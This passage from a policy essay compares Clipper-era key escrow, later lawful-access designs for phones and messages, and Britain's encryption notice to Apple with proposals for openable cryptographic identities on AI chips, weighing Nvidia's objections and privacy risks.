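Nvidia has better support for its claim that Clipper created centralised weaknesses that adversaries could exploit. Every chip contained the family key, and one workstation held the complete unit keys of a batch. But Nvidia gives no example of anyone exploiting these weaknesses, and so few people used Clipper that thieves had little reason to try. Nvidia also says that the government's access undermined users' confidence. Buyers stayed away, and critics distrusted a system whose keys the government held. But price and the availability of software encryption would also have put buyers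 off, and it is hard to know how much each reason mattered.

Nvidia also says that there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor, and cites Spectre and Meltdown, two accidental processor flaws that governments and industry rushed to address. Clipper's access was deliberate, and the White House announced it publicly, though the details were classified. The AI-chip proposals that Congress has debated are also public. An objection to secrecy doesn't apply to a published mechanism, though such a mechanism can still contain accidental flaws, which is the cryptographers' point about complexity.

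Nvidia accepts optional monitoring software that the user controls, such as a phone's "find my phone" feature, and tools that monitor performance with the customer's knowledge and consent. This position is clear and sensible, but the company has since moved away from part of it. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. On 30 November 2026 it made the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that these companies must use it to prove where their chips are.

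Fleet Intelligence is software used here to check location, so requiring it is consistent with refusing to build a kill switch. But it is no longer optional for these customers. Nvidia can still object to a law that requires location checks, for instance because the law might be badly drafted or require new hardware, but it can't easily argue that monitoring is acceptable only when the customer chooses it.

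Nvidia had a lot of money at stake when it published the statement. Washington had recently lifted its ban on selling China the H20, the chip the Chinese regulator was questioning, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches*. A firm denial could reassure Chinese customers and help Nvidia resist new requirements at home. Nvidia may also have taken a softer position in private. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, recalled Nvidia's staff telling him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm the remark.

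None of this makes the security argument wrong, but it is a reason to rely on cryptographers' papers for the argument and to check any claims Nvidia adds. Cryptographers were making the argument in 1997, long before there were AI chips to sell to China.

### Whether the argument covers a chip's identity

None of the three papers considers an openable identity that reveals no data. The 1997 paper is explicitly about access to plaintext, the readable content of a message or file. It also distinguishes keys that keep data secret from keys that prove who somebody is, and argues that nobody has a legitimate need to recover the second kind. A thief with a copy of a signature key could impersonate its owner. An openable identity can follow this rule, because the opening authority needs a key that decrypts serial numbers, not a copy of any chip's signing key.

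Several of the other worries still apply. The owner couldn't remove the encrypted serial number from a chip's replies, and might never learn that somebody had read it. The opening key would also have to remain secret for as long as anyone cared where the chips had been, because a thief could use it to identify the chip behind any recorded reply, however old. Clipper caused the same loss of forward secrecy, but it put conversations at risk rather than serial numbers. If the manufacturer had fused the authority's public key into the hardware, nobody could replace it in chips already sold. Smugglers would also try to keep their chips away from anyone who might ask for a reply.

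The objections about speed and scale are much weaker for AI chips. An investigator tracing a smuggled chip could wait a week for an answer, and a single authority might open the chips, instead of thousands of police agencies asking for keys at all hours. That authority could then keep its key offline, in several parts, as Abelson and colleagues recommend for very valuable keys. A government that wanted to check chips continuously would lose this advantage, because the key would have to be available all the time.

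An authority set up to trace smuggled chips could begin opening identities in bulk. The cryptography would allow this, so only the rules and the people applying them could prevent it. The 2021 paper by Abelson and colleagues uses a test from a Carnegie Endowment study of access to phones, which is that the means of opening one phone should not open any other. A system in which a single key opens every chip's identity fails that test.

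The same authors don't reject every control built into a machine. They cite speed cameras and the photocopier software that blocks the copying of banknotes as examples of surveillance limited to a specific purpose. The photocopier software works against the wishes of some users, who can't easily remove it. But it can do only one thing, and it doesn't depend on a secret key that would let a thief identify every photocopier in the world.

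## The case that lawful access can be built and governed

Clipper's supporters accepted that police access carried some risk, but they thought careful engineering and strict rules could make it small. They thought a telephone network the police could not tap would be worse. They also saw the chip as a first attempt. If they were right, its failure is evidence against one design and one set of rules, and a government could still build a better system.

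### What the government promised

Most telephones in 1993 had no encryption. The White House announced Clipper in its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993), offering the public a stronger cipher than many already on sale and promising that the police would gain no new authority to listen. An agent would still need a wiretap order, and the key would be split between two separate bodies so that no official could listen alone.

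The FBI feared losing wiretapping, which by its own account had helped jail tens of thousands of criminals over 25 years. It wanted a proposed law called Digital Telephony, which would require telephone companies to keep their networks tappable, and Clipper, which would let agents decrypt the calls they tapped.

The administration rejected both a ban on encryption and the idea that every American had a right to an unbreakable product. In the White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994), it promised to develop escrow software with industry and look at alternatives to the chip, and said it had no plan to require any particular technology.

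Dorothy Denning, the Georgetown University computer scientist who had helped review Skipjack, gave the fullest technical defence in her testimony to Congress, *Testimony Before the Subcommittee on Technology, Environment, and Aviation* (1994). She pointed out that a corrupt officer would need accomplices in both escrow agencies. The system also kept records of each key from its creation to its deletion from the police decryption equipment, so an auditor could check whether investigators had decrypted calls made outside the period covered by the court order.

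Denning concluded that Clipper would protect people from illegal government wiretaps far better than anything they had. She was comparing it with the telephones of 1994, which anyone with access to the line could tap, while her opponents were comparing it with strong encryption without escrowed keys. Much of their disagreement came from this difference in baseline, and Denning's baseline became less relevant as free encryption software spread.

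Some critics wanted the police to receive only the session key for each call, not the chip's permanent key. Denning replied that one investigation could involve hundreds of calls a day, and that asking permission for each call would seriously jeopardise the investigation. This was a judgement about convenience, which a faster system might have changed.

She also argued that escrow was the more cautious choice because a government could reverse it. If the safeguards failed, the agents could destroy the unit keys and leave everyone with strong encryption, whereas escrow would be extremely hard to add once other products were widespread. She was right about the difficulty of adding escrow later, but her claim that it could be reversed assumes that nobody has kept a copy of the keys. Even after the unit keys were destroyed, anyone with the family key could still have read the serial numbers in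 the LEAF.

Denning said that the reviewers had examined the secret method for making the LEAF and found no way for it to expose keys. Blaze's attack, later that year, let owners keep the police out without exposing any keys. Denning had raised that danger only for escrow in software. She had said that Clipper guaranteed escrow whatever the user did, which the attack disproved.

She did not expect every criminal to use Clipper voluntarily, but in a 1994 article in Elon University's archive of internet predictions, she thought the market could conceivably come to favour escrow. Companies might want spare keys to protect themselves, government orders would increase the supply of escrowed products, and criminals might buy them to communicate with everybody else. This was a reasonable forecast about how standards spread, but buyers chose other products.

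### Escrow that users could check

Clipper's users had to trust a classified cipher and a workstation that had held their complete unit key. Silvio Micali, a cryptographer at MIT, proposed an alternative that required neither. In his "fair cryptosystem", users choose their own keys and split the secret key among several trustees, who can check that their shares are genuine.

The method works with public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a person's public key but only the matching secret key can decrypt it. In one common type, the public key is the remainder when a fixed number *g*, raised to the power of the secret key, is divided by a large prime. Computing the public key from the secret key is easy, but when the numbers are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to compute the secret key from the public key on an ordinary computer.

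In a small example, *g* is 5 and the prime is 23. A user picks two shares, 4 and 9, which add up to the secret key, 13. The public key is the remainder when 5^13 is divided by 23, which is 21. The user gives one share to each trustee and publishes the remainders for 5^4 and 5^9, which are 4 and 11. The first trustee checks that 5^4 leaves 4, and the second checks that 5^9 leaves 11. Anybody can then multiply the published values, 4 and 11, to get 44, which leaves a remainder of 21, the same as the public key. The trustees now know that their shares add up to the right secret key, although neither has seen the other's.

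A user who handed in a worthless share would fail the check. Micali therefore believed that criminals could not misuse the system, and by August 1994 the United States government had taken a licence to it. That month, Kilian and Leighton showed in *Failsafe Key Escrow* (1994) that criminals could misuse it.

Joseph Kilian found the weakness, which came from letting users choose their own keys. A criminal can choose an official public key that also contains a second, "shadow" public key, which anyone can extract with a published formula. The criminal gives the trustees honest shares of the official secret key but keeps the shadow secret key. A friend encrypts a message with the shadow public key, then encrypts the result with the official public key so that it looks normal. When the police obtain the official secret key and remove the outer layer, they find a second layer they cannot decrypt.

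An official public key has plenty of room to hide a shadow key. In RSA, a widely used public-key system, a public key consists of two large numbers. If the first is *k* binary digits long, a user can hide about *k* digits in the second and another *k*/2 in the first. The official keys are still valid, so they pass the trustees' checks. The government would even help the criminals by publishing their shadow keys in its directory.

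Tom Leighton's repair was to have the user and the authorities choose the key together:

1. The authorities pick a random number *B* and commit to it, the equivalent of putting it in a sealed envelope.
2. The user picks a secret number *A*, announces *g*^*A*, and divides *A* among the trustees, who check their shares as before.
3. The authorities reveal *B* to the user. The user's secret key is *A* + *B*, and the public key is *g*^*A* multiplied by *g*^*B*.

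If *A* is 13 and *B* is 6 in the small example, the secret key is 19. The public key is the remainder when 21 × 8 = 168 is divided by 23, which is 7. Dividing 5^19 by 23 also leaves 7, so the two keys match. Because the user had to fix *A* before seeing *B*, the user could not steer the final key towards one with a hidden message in it. The authorities could not steer it towards a weak key either, since they had to fix *B* before they saw anything of *A*. The method also protects users who carelessly choose their birthday as *A*, because *B* is still random.

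Kilian and Leighton were careful not to overstate what this achieved. They gave only a sketch of the hardest part of the proof, and they had to forbid odd entries in the directory, since a criminal could otherwise hide a shadow key in a made-up middle name. Criminals could also ignore the system and use other encryption, so the repair stopped escrow from making secret communication easier but did not ensure that the police could always listen.

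By 1997 there were many more designs, which Denning (1997) catalogued in *Descriptions of Key Escrow Systems*. Mihir Bellare and Shafi Goldwasser addressed the danger that a new government would take all the escrowed keys at once. In their scheme, the trustees hold only part of each secret key and must find the rest by computation. If the missing part has 80 binary digits, the best method takes about 2^40 steps, or roughly a trillion. A police force could do that for one suspect, but doing it for a million people would take a million times as much computation. They also designed the scheme so that nobody could start the computation before the trustees had combined their shares. However, computers keep getting cheaper, so the same computation may offer the public little protection a decade later.

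Eric Verheul's binding cryptography was designed to expose recovery data that would not work. The sender encrypts the session key once for the recipient and once for a recovery agent, and adds about 320 bits of "binding data". A network operator can use this data to check that both copies contain the same key, without learning the key. Clipper's 16-bit checksum could not do this. An openable identity for AI chips would come with the same kind of proof. Later cryptography therefore fixed some of the flaws in the LEAF, although two people could still encrypt their message with something else first.

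### Seized phones and live messages

The dispute revived in 2014, when Apple and Google began encrypting phones with keys they did not hold. In 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple help it unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, then dropped the case when an outside party found another way to unlock it. In *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018), a committee of the US National Academies considered whether anything better was possible. Ernie Brickell, who had reviewed Skipjack with Denning 25 years earlier, was among those who described possible designs to the committee.

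The committee did not recommend for or against access. It gave legislators eight questions to ask of any proposal, including whether it would work at the scale the police wanted, how it would affect security, how much it would cost and how other countries would respond. The committee's approach was more open than the position Abelson and colleagues had taken in 2015, but it assumed that legislators would have a design to evaluate, and some designs existed by 2018.

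Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, proposed a lawful access system for phones called CLEAR. The manufacturer keeps a private key in a vault and puts the matching public key in every phone. Each phone encrypts its owner's passcode with the public key and stores the result. Police who have the phone and a warrant can make it display the encrypted passcode, which they send to the manufacturer. The manufacturer decrypts the passcode and sends it back. Using it to unlock the phone permanently freezes the phone's contents, so the police cannot plant evidence, and an owner who gets the phone back will know it was unlocked.

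Ozzie's best argument was that phone makers already guard the keys they use to sign software updates, and that a thief could do great damage with those too. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, answered that a company uses its signing keys rarely and under its own control, but would have to use the CLEAR key for thousands of requests from police forces it could not easily check.

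Another cryptographer, Eran Tromer, soon found a more specific fault. A spy who had stolen a locked phone could rig a second phone to display the stolen phone's encrypted passcode, then arrange for the police to seize the second phone. The police would obtain the passcode and type it into the rigged phone, which would transmit it to the spy. A better check on which phone was making the request might prevent this attack, but Abelson and colleagues had expected complicated access systems to contain this kind of mistake.

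In *Lawful Device Access without Mass Surveillance Risk* (2018), Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, proposed a form of lawful access that would be physically impractical to use for mass surveillance. Each phone would store a copy of its passcode in a component that software can write to but not read. To retrieve it, investigators would have to attach equipment to the phone, present an authorisation code that works only for that phone, and stay connected for a long period, such as 72 hours. A thief who stole the manufacturer's entire list of codes would still have to steal each phone and keep it for three days. The main objection is that some of the people owners fear most, such as border guards and authoritarian governments, can hold a phone for as long as they like and may be able to force the manufacturer to supply the code. The scheme also depends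 on tamper-resistant hardware, which people may learn to defeat.

Neither design gives the police access to messages while people are sending them. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, published a proposal for such access on the website Lawfare in 2018. A messaging company tells each phone which other phones belong to a conversation. They suggested that, with a warrant, the company could secretly add the police as another participant. The sender's phone would then encrypt a copy for this "ghost user", and nobody would have to weaken the cipher or store any keys.

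Levy and Robinson preferred such a system to hacking suspects' phones. Hacking relies on flaws that the government keeps secret, and, as The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* recounts, they thought this incompatible with demands that governments disclose every flaw they find. They also expected the details of any access scheme to become public. In 2019, 47 companies, organisations and experts replied in an open letter that the ghost would require messaging apps to deceive their users. These apps tell people who has joined a conversation, and many let users compare codes to make sure nobody else is listening. The company would have to make the app hide the extra participant. Messages would still be encrypted, but users could no longer rely on the list of participants to know who could read them.

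Green returned to the subject with Gabriel Kaptchuk and Gijs Van Laer in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (2021). They wanted to make secret mass surveillance impossible even for people who had the keys. In their design, the police cannot activate a warrant without leaving an entry on a public ledger. The entry need not name the suspect, but outsiders can see from the ledger, for example, how many warrants are active. The keys let the police read a message only if a warrant covered the account when the message was sent.

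Fairly standard cryptography was enough to build this for messages sent after a warrant begins. Reading older messages was much harder because it required extractable witness encryption, and no practical version of that existed. Such encryption locks data so that only someone with a particular proof can unlock it, in this case proof that the warrant is on the ledger. The ledger can expose a government that issues a million warrants, but it cannot stop one willing to do so openly.

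A Carnegie Endowment working group looked for common ground on encryption. It included Jim Baker, a former general counsel of the FBI, and Susan Landau, who co-wrote *Keys Under Doormats*. The group's 2019 paper, *Moving the Encryption Policy Conversation Forward*, distinguished data stored on a device from messages in transit. The group thought access to seized phones was worth further discussion, because a design could require the police to physically hold the phone. It saw no comparable way forward for live messages, which an agency can intercept remotely, in bulk and without anyone noticing.

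Identifying AI chips looks more like the second case, because an investigator would do it over a network. Savage's best safeguard, requiring physical possession of the device, doesn't help here, since an investigator who already has the chip can look for its serial number directly. A public ledger would be easier to adapt, and it could show how many identities an authority had opened. But the authority would often want to know which chip produced an old reply, and Green and his colleagues found no practical cryptography that could enforce the use of a ledger for that kind of retrospective access. The public would have to trust the key holders to publish every opening.

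### How often encryption stops the police

Blaze could fairly say that the FBI's fears had not come true in 2010, when Blaze's wiretap figures show that encryption was rare and never kept the police from getting evidence. By 2019, after encrypted messaging apps had become popular, those fears had partly come true. The federal courts' *Wiretap Report* for that year counts 3,225 authorised wiretaps. Investigators met encryption in 464 of them, about 14 per cent, and could not decrypt the messages in 438 (334 of 343 state cases and 104 of 121 federal ones).

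These numbers can overstate or understate how much encryption hinders investigators. A wiretap with some unreadable messages may still produce enough evidence for a conviction, through ordinary calls or the messages of a less careful accomplice. But the report, like Blaze's figures, omits wiretaps that investigators never requested. It also omits intelligence surveillance and seized phones that police cannot unlock.

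Locked phones are an important omission. The best-known figure for them came from the FBI, which repeatedly said that it had been unable to get into about 7,800 devices in the 2017 financial year. In May 2018 it admitted that a programming error had caused it to count many devices more than once, and the *Washington Post* reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. That is still a lot of phones, but investigators can sometimes get around the lock. They may find the same data in an online backup or buy a tool that unlocks the phone.

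The claimed need for access is therefore stronger than Blaze's figures suggest and weaker than the FBI's suggested. That need is for the contents of messages and phones, and none of these statistics measures how often investigators have failed to trace a smuggled AI chip.

### Britain's orders to Apple

Britain has already legislated for lawful access. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which obliges it to maintain the ability to help when it receives a warrant. This can include removing encryption that the company has applied. Legal scholars Keenan and Basri (2026) point out in *The Ticker Tape* that a notice does not itself authorise surveillance. The company needs permission to reveal that it has received a notice.

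The dispute concerns backups, photos and other files in iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Apple normally keeps the keys in its data centres and can decrypt the files if it receives a warrant. This makes Apple in effect an escrow agent, although it holds the keys to run its service and help customers who lose their passwords. Customers who turn on Advanced Data Protection keep most of the keys on their own devices, so Apple can no longer read the files or act as escrow agent.

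The Home Office gave Apple a notice in January 2025, according to EFF. Computer Weekly reported that a tribunal document, based on assumed facts, described an order covering all iCloud data, not only files under Advanced Data Protection. Press reports said the order applied to customers worldwide. Apple did not build a new means of access. It withdrew Advanced Data Protection from Britain in February and challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases.

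The American government also objected. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Six weeks later the *Financial Times* reported a new order, issued in September and apparently limited to British users. In October 2025 the tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim, according to Liberty (2026), a civil-liberties group with its own case, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

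Throughout this time the Home Office refused to confirm that any notice existed, but on 19 November 2026 the tribunal stated that the government had given Apple one. The judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), considered newspaper reports that cited Home Office sources and public statements by American officials. They concluded that confirming the notice would tell Britain's enemies nothing they could not already find elsewhere. Keenan and Basri believe that no British court had previously confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

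The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and the notice's contents remain secret. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), Apple argues that the Act does not allow the government to regulate the security features a company offers at all, and that the notice interferes with human rights more than its purpose requires. The government's answer is close to the White House's in 1993. In *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, Alexander Martin (2026) quotes the government's argument that judges can already authorise a search of a criminal's home or car, and that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain an ability it has had for years.

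The British system has an advantage over Clipper as an example of governed access. Parliament passed the law, and a company can ask for a review by a judicial commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal, whereas the Attorney General could rewrite Clipper's release procedures. But the Clinton administration announced its chip and published the procedures. British customers lost a security feature, and for almost two years their government would not say whether it had given the order.

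### The European roadmap

The European Union has been slower and more open. In June 2025 the European Commission (2025) promised a technology roadmap on encryption for 2026, which would identify and evaluate ways for the police to reach encrypted data "while safeguarding cybersecurity and fundamental rights". According to eucrim's *Commission Roadmap on Access to Data for Law Enforcement Purposes*, the Commission set up an expert group to advise on the roadmap and plans to support new decryption tools for Europol, the EU's police agency, from 2030.

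Technical experts had asked for a say before the June announcement. In a May 2025 open letter, which EDRi published as *Technical experts call on Commissioner Virkkunen for a seat on the table* (2025), 39 organisations and 43 individuals called for an approach based on scientific evidence. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, complained in a commentary that officials had no concrete solution and were hoping for a "magic bullet". Abelson and colleagues made the same complaint about Comey and Cameron in 2015. An expert group could answer it by publishing a design that outsiders can attack, as Ozzie and Savage did.

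European legislators have been more cautious about private messages. On 9 July 2026 the European Parliament voted on a temporary exemption from privacy law that lets companies voluntarily scan their customers' communications for child sexual-abuse material. It backed a narrower version (European Parliament, *Combating child sexual abuse*, 2026) and sought to exclude end-to-end encrypted chats (Euronews, *EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime*, 2026). The vote concerned voluntary scanning, so it did not settle what the police may demand with a warrant.

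## The case that identifying a chip is different from reading messages

Clipper, the designs for opening phones and Britain's orders to Apple all concern access to what people have said, written or stored. Someone could reject all three and still think a government could reasonably find out which chip sent a particular report. On this view, Clipper is the wrong comparison for AI chips, because a serial number contains no message and because the parties to the system have different reasons for cooperating.

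The fullest version of the argument comes from the cryptographers Joe Kilian and Erez Petrank, who were not thinking about AI. Kilian had already shown how criminals could hide shadow keys in Micali's fair cryptosystem. In a 1997 technical report, *Identity Escrow*, the two applied key escrow to identification instead of communication, and they expanded the report into a paper of the same name in 1998.

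### A parking garage with sealed names

Kilian and Petrank's main example is an automated parking garage. The owner needs to know that each driver is a customer, but normally has no reason to know which one. If somebody is murdered there one night, though, the police will want to know who was inside. The owner can't tell them if all customers use the same secret code. Recording every name would solve that problem, but it would also create a record of everyone's movements. Kilian and Petrank thought that systems like this collected too much information because they had only one chance to collect it.

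Identity escrow has four parties. The issuer gives each driver a certificate. The driver, called the identifier in the paper, uses it at the gate, which is the verifier. The gate checks that the certificate is valid and that the escrow agent could recover the driver's name from the exchange, but it doesn't learn the name. The escrow agent can recover the name if the gate hands over its record of the exchange. With AI chips, the manufacturer would be the issuer, the chip would be the identifier, and the opening authority would be the escrow agent. The verifier would be whoever asks the chip to prove that it has a valid certificate.

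The name has to look different each time the driver encrypts it, or the encrypted version would itself work as a name. ElGamal encryption, which the paper uses, does this by mixing in a fresh random number. Take the small numbers from Micali's scheme again, with *g* equal to 5 and remainders after division by 23. If the authority's secret key is 6, its public key is the remainder of 5^6, which is 8. A chip whose number is 7 picks a random number, say 3, and sends two values:

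- the remainder of 5^3, which is 10
- the remainder of 7 × 8^3, which is 19

Next time, the chip picks 4 and sends 4 and 14. The two pairs look unrelated to an outsider. The authority raises 10, the first value of the first pair, to the power of its secret key, 6. The remainder of 10^6 is 6, so the chip multiplied its number by 6. Only 7 leaves 19 when multiplied by 6, so the chip's number is 7. The same steps recover 7 from the second pair.

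A chip could be rigged to encrypt a meaningless number, so the verifier also needs proof that the encrypted contents are genuine. In one of the paper's schemes, the certificate is a pair of secret numbers, mathematically related in a way that only the issuer can produce. The identifier splits each number into two factors and puts the factors, along with various products of them, into digital sealed envelopes. The escrow agent's key opens the envelopes that contain the name. The verifier picks one of five tests at random, and the identifier opens the envelopes needed for that test. The opened numbers look random, but all five tests can succeed only if the certificate is real. A cheater therefore has at least a one in five chance of being caught in each round, and the chance of escaping detection is at most about 1 in 87 after 20 rounds and 1 in 5 billion after 100. The Clipper chip had no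 such test for the serial number inside the LEAF.

Kilian and Petrank acknowledged that they had no formal proof that their schemes were secure. In *An Identity Escrow Scheme with Appointed Verifiers* (2001), Camenisch and Lysyanskaya supplied a formal model and a scheme that they proved secure under common assumptions about hard problems in number theory. In their model, users state the condition under which somebody may reveal their identity each time they authenticate. An AI chip's reply could include the condition that the authority may open it only if the chip is running unapproved firmware. An official would still have to judge whether the condition had been met, but a court could check that decision against the stated condition.

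### Who gains from complying

Neither person on a Clipper call gained anything from sending a LEAF. Kilian and Petrank thought this was a general problem with key escrow, because both parties lose by following the system and gain by bypassing it, which is usually easy. If two callers agree to encrypt their conversation some other way, neither will object. The garage, however, wants the proof, so it won't admit a driver who leaves out the sealed name.

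Kilian and Petrank also expected less abuse than with key escrow for communications, which requires the authorities to be able to collect anybody's calls without asking. The escrow agent for the garage has nothing to open until the verifier asks for help, so its equipment could sit in a bank vault until then. They accepted that adding an escrow agent almost always makes a system less secure, as Abelson and colleagues also argue, but offered the vault as a way to limit the damage.

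An AI chip's owner may need things that others control, such as a software update, a connection to a cloud service or a licence to run. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a licensing scheme in which a regulator would renew the licence and the chip maker would administer it. Each provider could require a valid reply, with the serial number sealed inside, before supplying anything.

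How much pressure this puts on the owner depends on what the provider can withhold. An owner could download an update with one compliant chip and copy it to a thousand that don't comply, unless the manufacturer encrypted it separately for each chip. A cloud connection matters to a company that rents out its chips, but much less to a laboratory that trains its own models on site. If a chip is designed not to work without a licence, the owner has to get one, but whoever issues the licences can then disable the chip.

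Kilian and Petrank's argument has another gap when it is applied to chips instead of garages. A company renting a chip wants to know that it is genuine, and an anonymous signature is enough for that. The company has little reason to care whether a government could discover the serial number, because if the chip leaked its data, it would sue the cloud company named in the contract. The regulator wants the chip's reply to contain a sealed name, and perhaps so does a manufacturer that fears punishment when its chips are smuggled. The argument therefore explains why an owner can't easily leave the name out once a verifier demands it, but it gives much less reason to think that verifiers would demand it without a law. And if the regulator is the verifier, it already has every reply, so the authority can open one without a request from anyone outside government.

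### Ten thousand reports and one breach

Suppose a country has 10,000 registered AI chips and bans firmware that hides how much computation a chip has done. Every month a verifier sends each chip a random number, and the chip returns a signed report with its firmware version and sealed serial number. This month 9,999 reports show approved firmware and one does not.

The verifier sends that single report to the opening authority, which decrypts the number inside. Investigators look up the number in the manufacturer's registry and visit the buyer listed there. In identity escrow based on group signatures, the authority and the issuer have to cooperate, because the authority recovers only a number and the issuer knows whose it is. Kilian and Petrank listed this as a weakness, since an issuer might refuse to help or go out of business, but noted that it could also protect anonymity.

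The investigators now know about only one chip. Clipper's family key would have let them read all 10,000 serial numbers, and ordinary attestation would have let the verifier link each chip's reports from month to month. This is the best case for the scheme, and it improves on both.

The owner stays anonymous only if nothing else in the chip's report identifies them. If 2,000 replies arrive within a minute from one data centre's network address, the verifier can guess who sent them without opening any of them. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya assume that users can communicate anonymously, for example through a chain of relays that hides where a message came from. A data centre could use such a chain, but it would lose most of this anonymity if a regulator also checked the chips' location.

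A verifier counting chips can't tell 10,000 chips from one chip answering 10,000 times unless it can link replies from the same chip. Cryptographers can solve this by making each chip add the same tag to all its replies for a month, then switch to a new one. The verifier could spot duplicates within the month, but nobody could use the tags to track a chip for longer than that.

A smuggled chip that never reports is a harder problem. If 9,999 valid replies arrive and one chip doesn't reply, the authority can find out which one is missing only by opening all the replies and crossing those chips off the list. This search removes everybody's privacy, which the scheme protects when a chip reports something incriminating. The authority could instead let the missing chip's licence expire, which requires no opening but does require the power to disable chips.

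### How writers on AI hardware treat Clipper

O'Gara and colleagues briefly describe Clipper as an attempt to use hardware for surveillance. They attribute its failure to several concerns, including privacy and weaknesses that could have led to leaks. They expect people to be sceptical of any similar-sounding proposal. Plans to monitor AI chips therefore need strong protections against abuse by governments, or they may fail too.

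This lesson about public trust is weaker than either side's usual claim about Clipper. O'Gara and colleagues don't argue that identifying a chip is fundamentally different from reading a message. They also leave out the chip's price and competition from software, which Blaze thought would have defeated Clipper anyway.

O'Gara and colleagues would first limit what governments monitor. High-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced as of 2023, so a government could leave out phones, ordinary computers and gaming cards. It could also reserve monitoring for risks of catastrophe or to national security. Chips would disclose only specified facts, to as few people as possible. Laws, or even constitutions, would set out who could see the information, with judicial review, protection for whistleblowers and public reporting. O'Gara and colleagues also want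 governments to review the rules at least once a year, since dangerous models may one day run on cheaper hardware.

An openable identity would fit most of this list, because it discloses a single number and its designers could publish how it works. It would fit less well with the proposal that disclosure should ideally happen only with the owner's knowledge and consent. An owner might agree to the sealed number when buying the chip but never learn that somebody had opened it. A duty to tell the owner afterwards, perhaps with a delay to protect an investigation, would help.

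O'Gara and colleagues also suggest that chips could enforce agreed rules themselves and so report less to regulators. That would be better for privacy, but it requires chips that can block their own use, which is what Nvidia objects to most in its statement.

Other writers disagree about how far on-chip governance should go. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting a second processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The second processor could prove claims about how an owner had used the chip without revealing everything else, and it could enforce rules set by anyone from the owner to a group of states. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues instead that on-chip governance would be at best a security vulnerability required by the government, and at worst a backdoor for watching all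 AI computing.

The second paper's example is a mechanism that inspects a chip's computations for signs of malicious use. Its objection is strong against that mechanism but much weaker against a chip that only signs a random number and includes its serial number. However, people who propose such hardware often want it to do more than identify the chip. The design with a second processor could also check a chip's location and limit how much training the chip does. So critics have some reason not to assess identification on its own.

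### What the serial numbers would reveal

Matching enough serial numbers against the registry would reveal a chip maker's customers, the size of their clusters and which sites belonged to the armed forces. A foreign intelligence service would be very interested to learn that several thousand chips sold to a defence contractor all responded from one remote valley, even if it could not read any of the data on them. O'Gara and colleagues add that leaks could make AI development more dangerous, because a company might hurry if it learned it was behind, or to stay ahead of leaks it feared.

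Defenders can reply that the verifier sees none of this and that the authority would open one identity at a time. That is a good answer to worries about a cloud company or a rival collecting the reports, but it does little to reassure an owner who expects the authority to open identities in bulk.

The registry is a risk even if the authority behaves perfectly, because anyone who stole it would learn who had bought chips, and how many, without decrypting anything. Chip makers already keep sales records that thieves can target, so a government registry would partly duplicate existing information, though it would put many companies' records in one place.

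O'Gara and colleagues similarly argue that authoritarian governments already have facial recognition and internet censorship, so it is unclear how much chip monitoring would add to their surveillance of the public. This is reasonable for ordinary citizens, but it would not reassure a foreign army.

### From identifying a chip to switching it off

Owners who fear that identification will lead to disabling can point to writing by people who favour these mechanisms. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location reports could let somebody deactivate chips found in countries under export controls. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* discusses chips that prove to a regulator that they are operating legitimately and stop working if they are not. It also warns that remote enforcement has serious downsides and may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is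 extremely high. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political, because many states would not accept one party having that much leverage over them.

A designer can give a chip an identity and leave out the extra parts that an off-switch needs, but a manufacturer that controls the chip's firmware might be able to add a way of disabling it later.

A law could forbid kill switches, though legislators would have to write the ban carefully. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the bill, which concerns location checks, "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the sentence it quotes from the bill only bars interpreting the bill as requiring one.

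The incentive argument makes the fear harder to answer, because it depends on a verifier being able to refuse the owner something the owner needs. If the verifier can refuse only a cloud connection, the sanction is mild and many owners can do without the connection. If the verifier can refuse a licence to run, very few owners can ignore the verifier, but the verifier can then stop the chip. It is difficult to see how supporters of openable identity could promise both that it will be hard to avoid and that it will give nobody an off-switch when a chip never leaves its owner's building.

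### Intel's processor serial number

People have already had a chance to object to a chip that revealed only its identity. On 20 January 1999 Intel unveiled the Pentium III, a processor for personal computers. Each chip had a unique 96-bit serial number that software could read. Intel said the number would make online shopping more secure and help companies keep track of their computers.

The following Monday, privacy groups called for a boycott of all Intel products. They planned a parody of the "Intel Inside" logo that read "Big Brother Inside". Barry Steinhardt of the American Civil Liberties Union, quoted in its *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside*, compared the number to a Social Security number that would follow people through cyberspace. Intel responded that same day by promising free software that would change the feature's default from on to off, according to CBS News' *Intel Bows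 To Privacy Concerns*.

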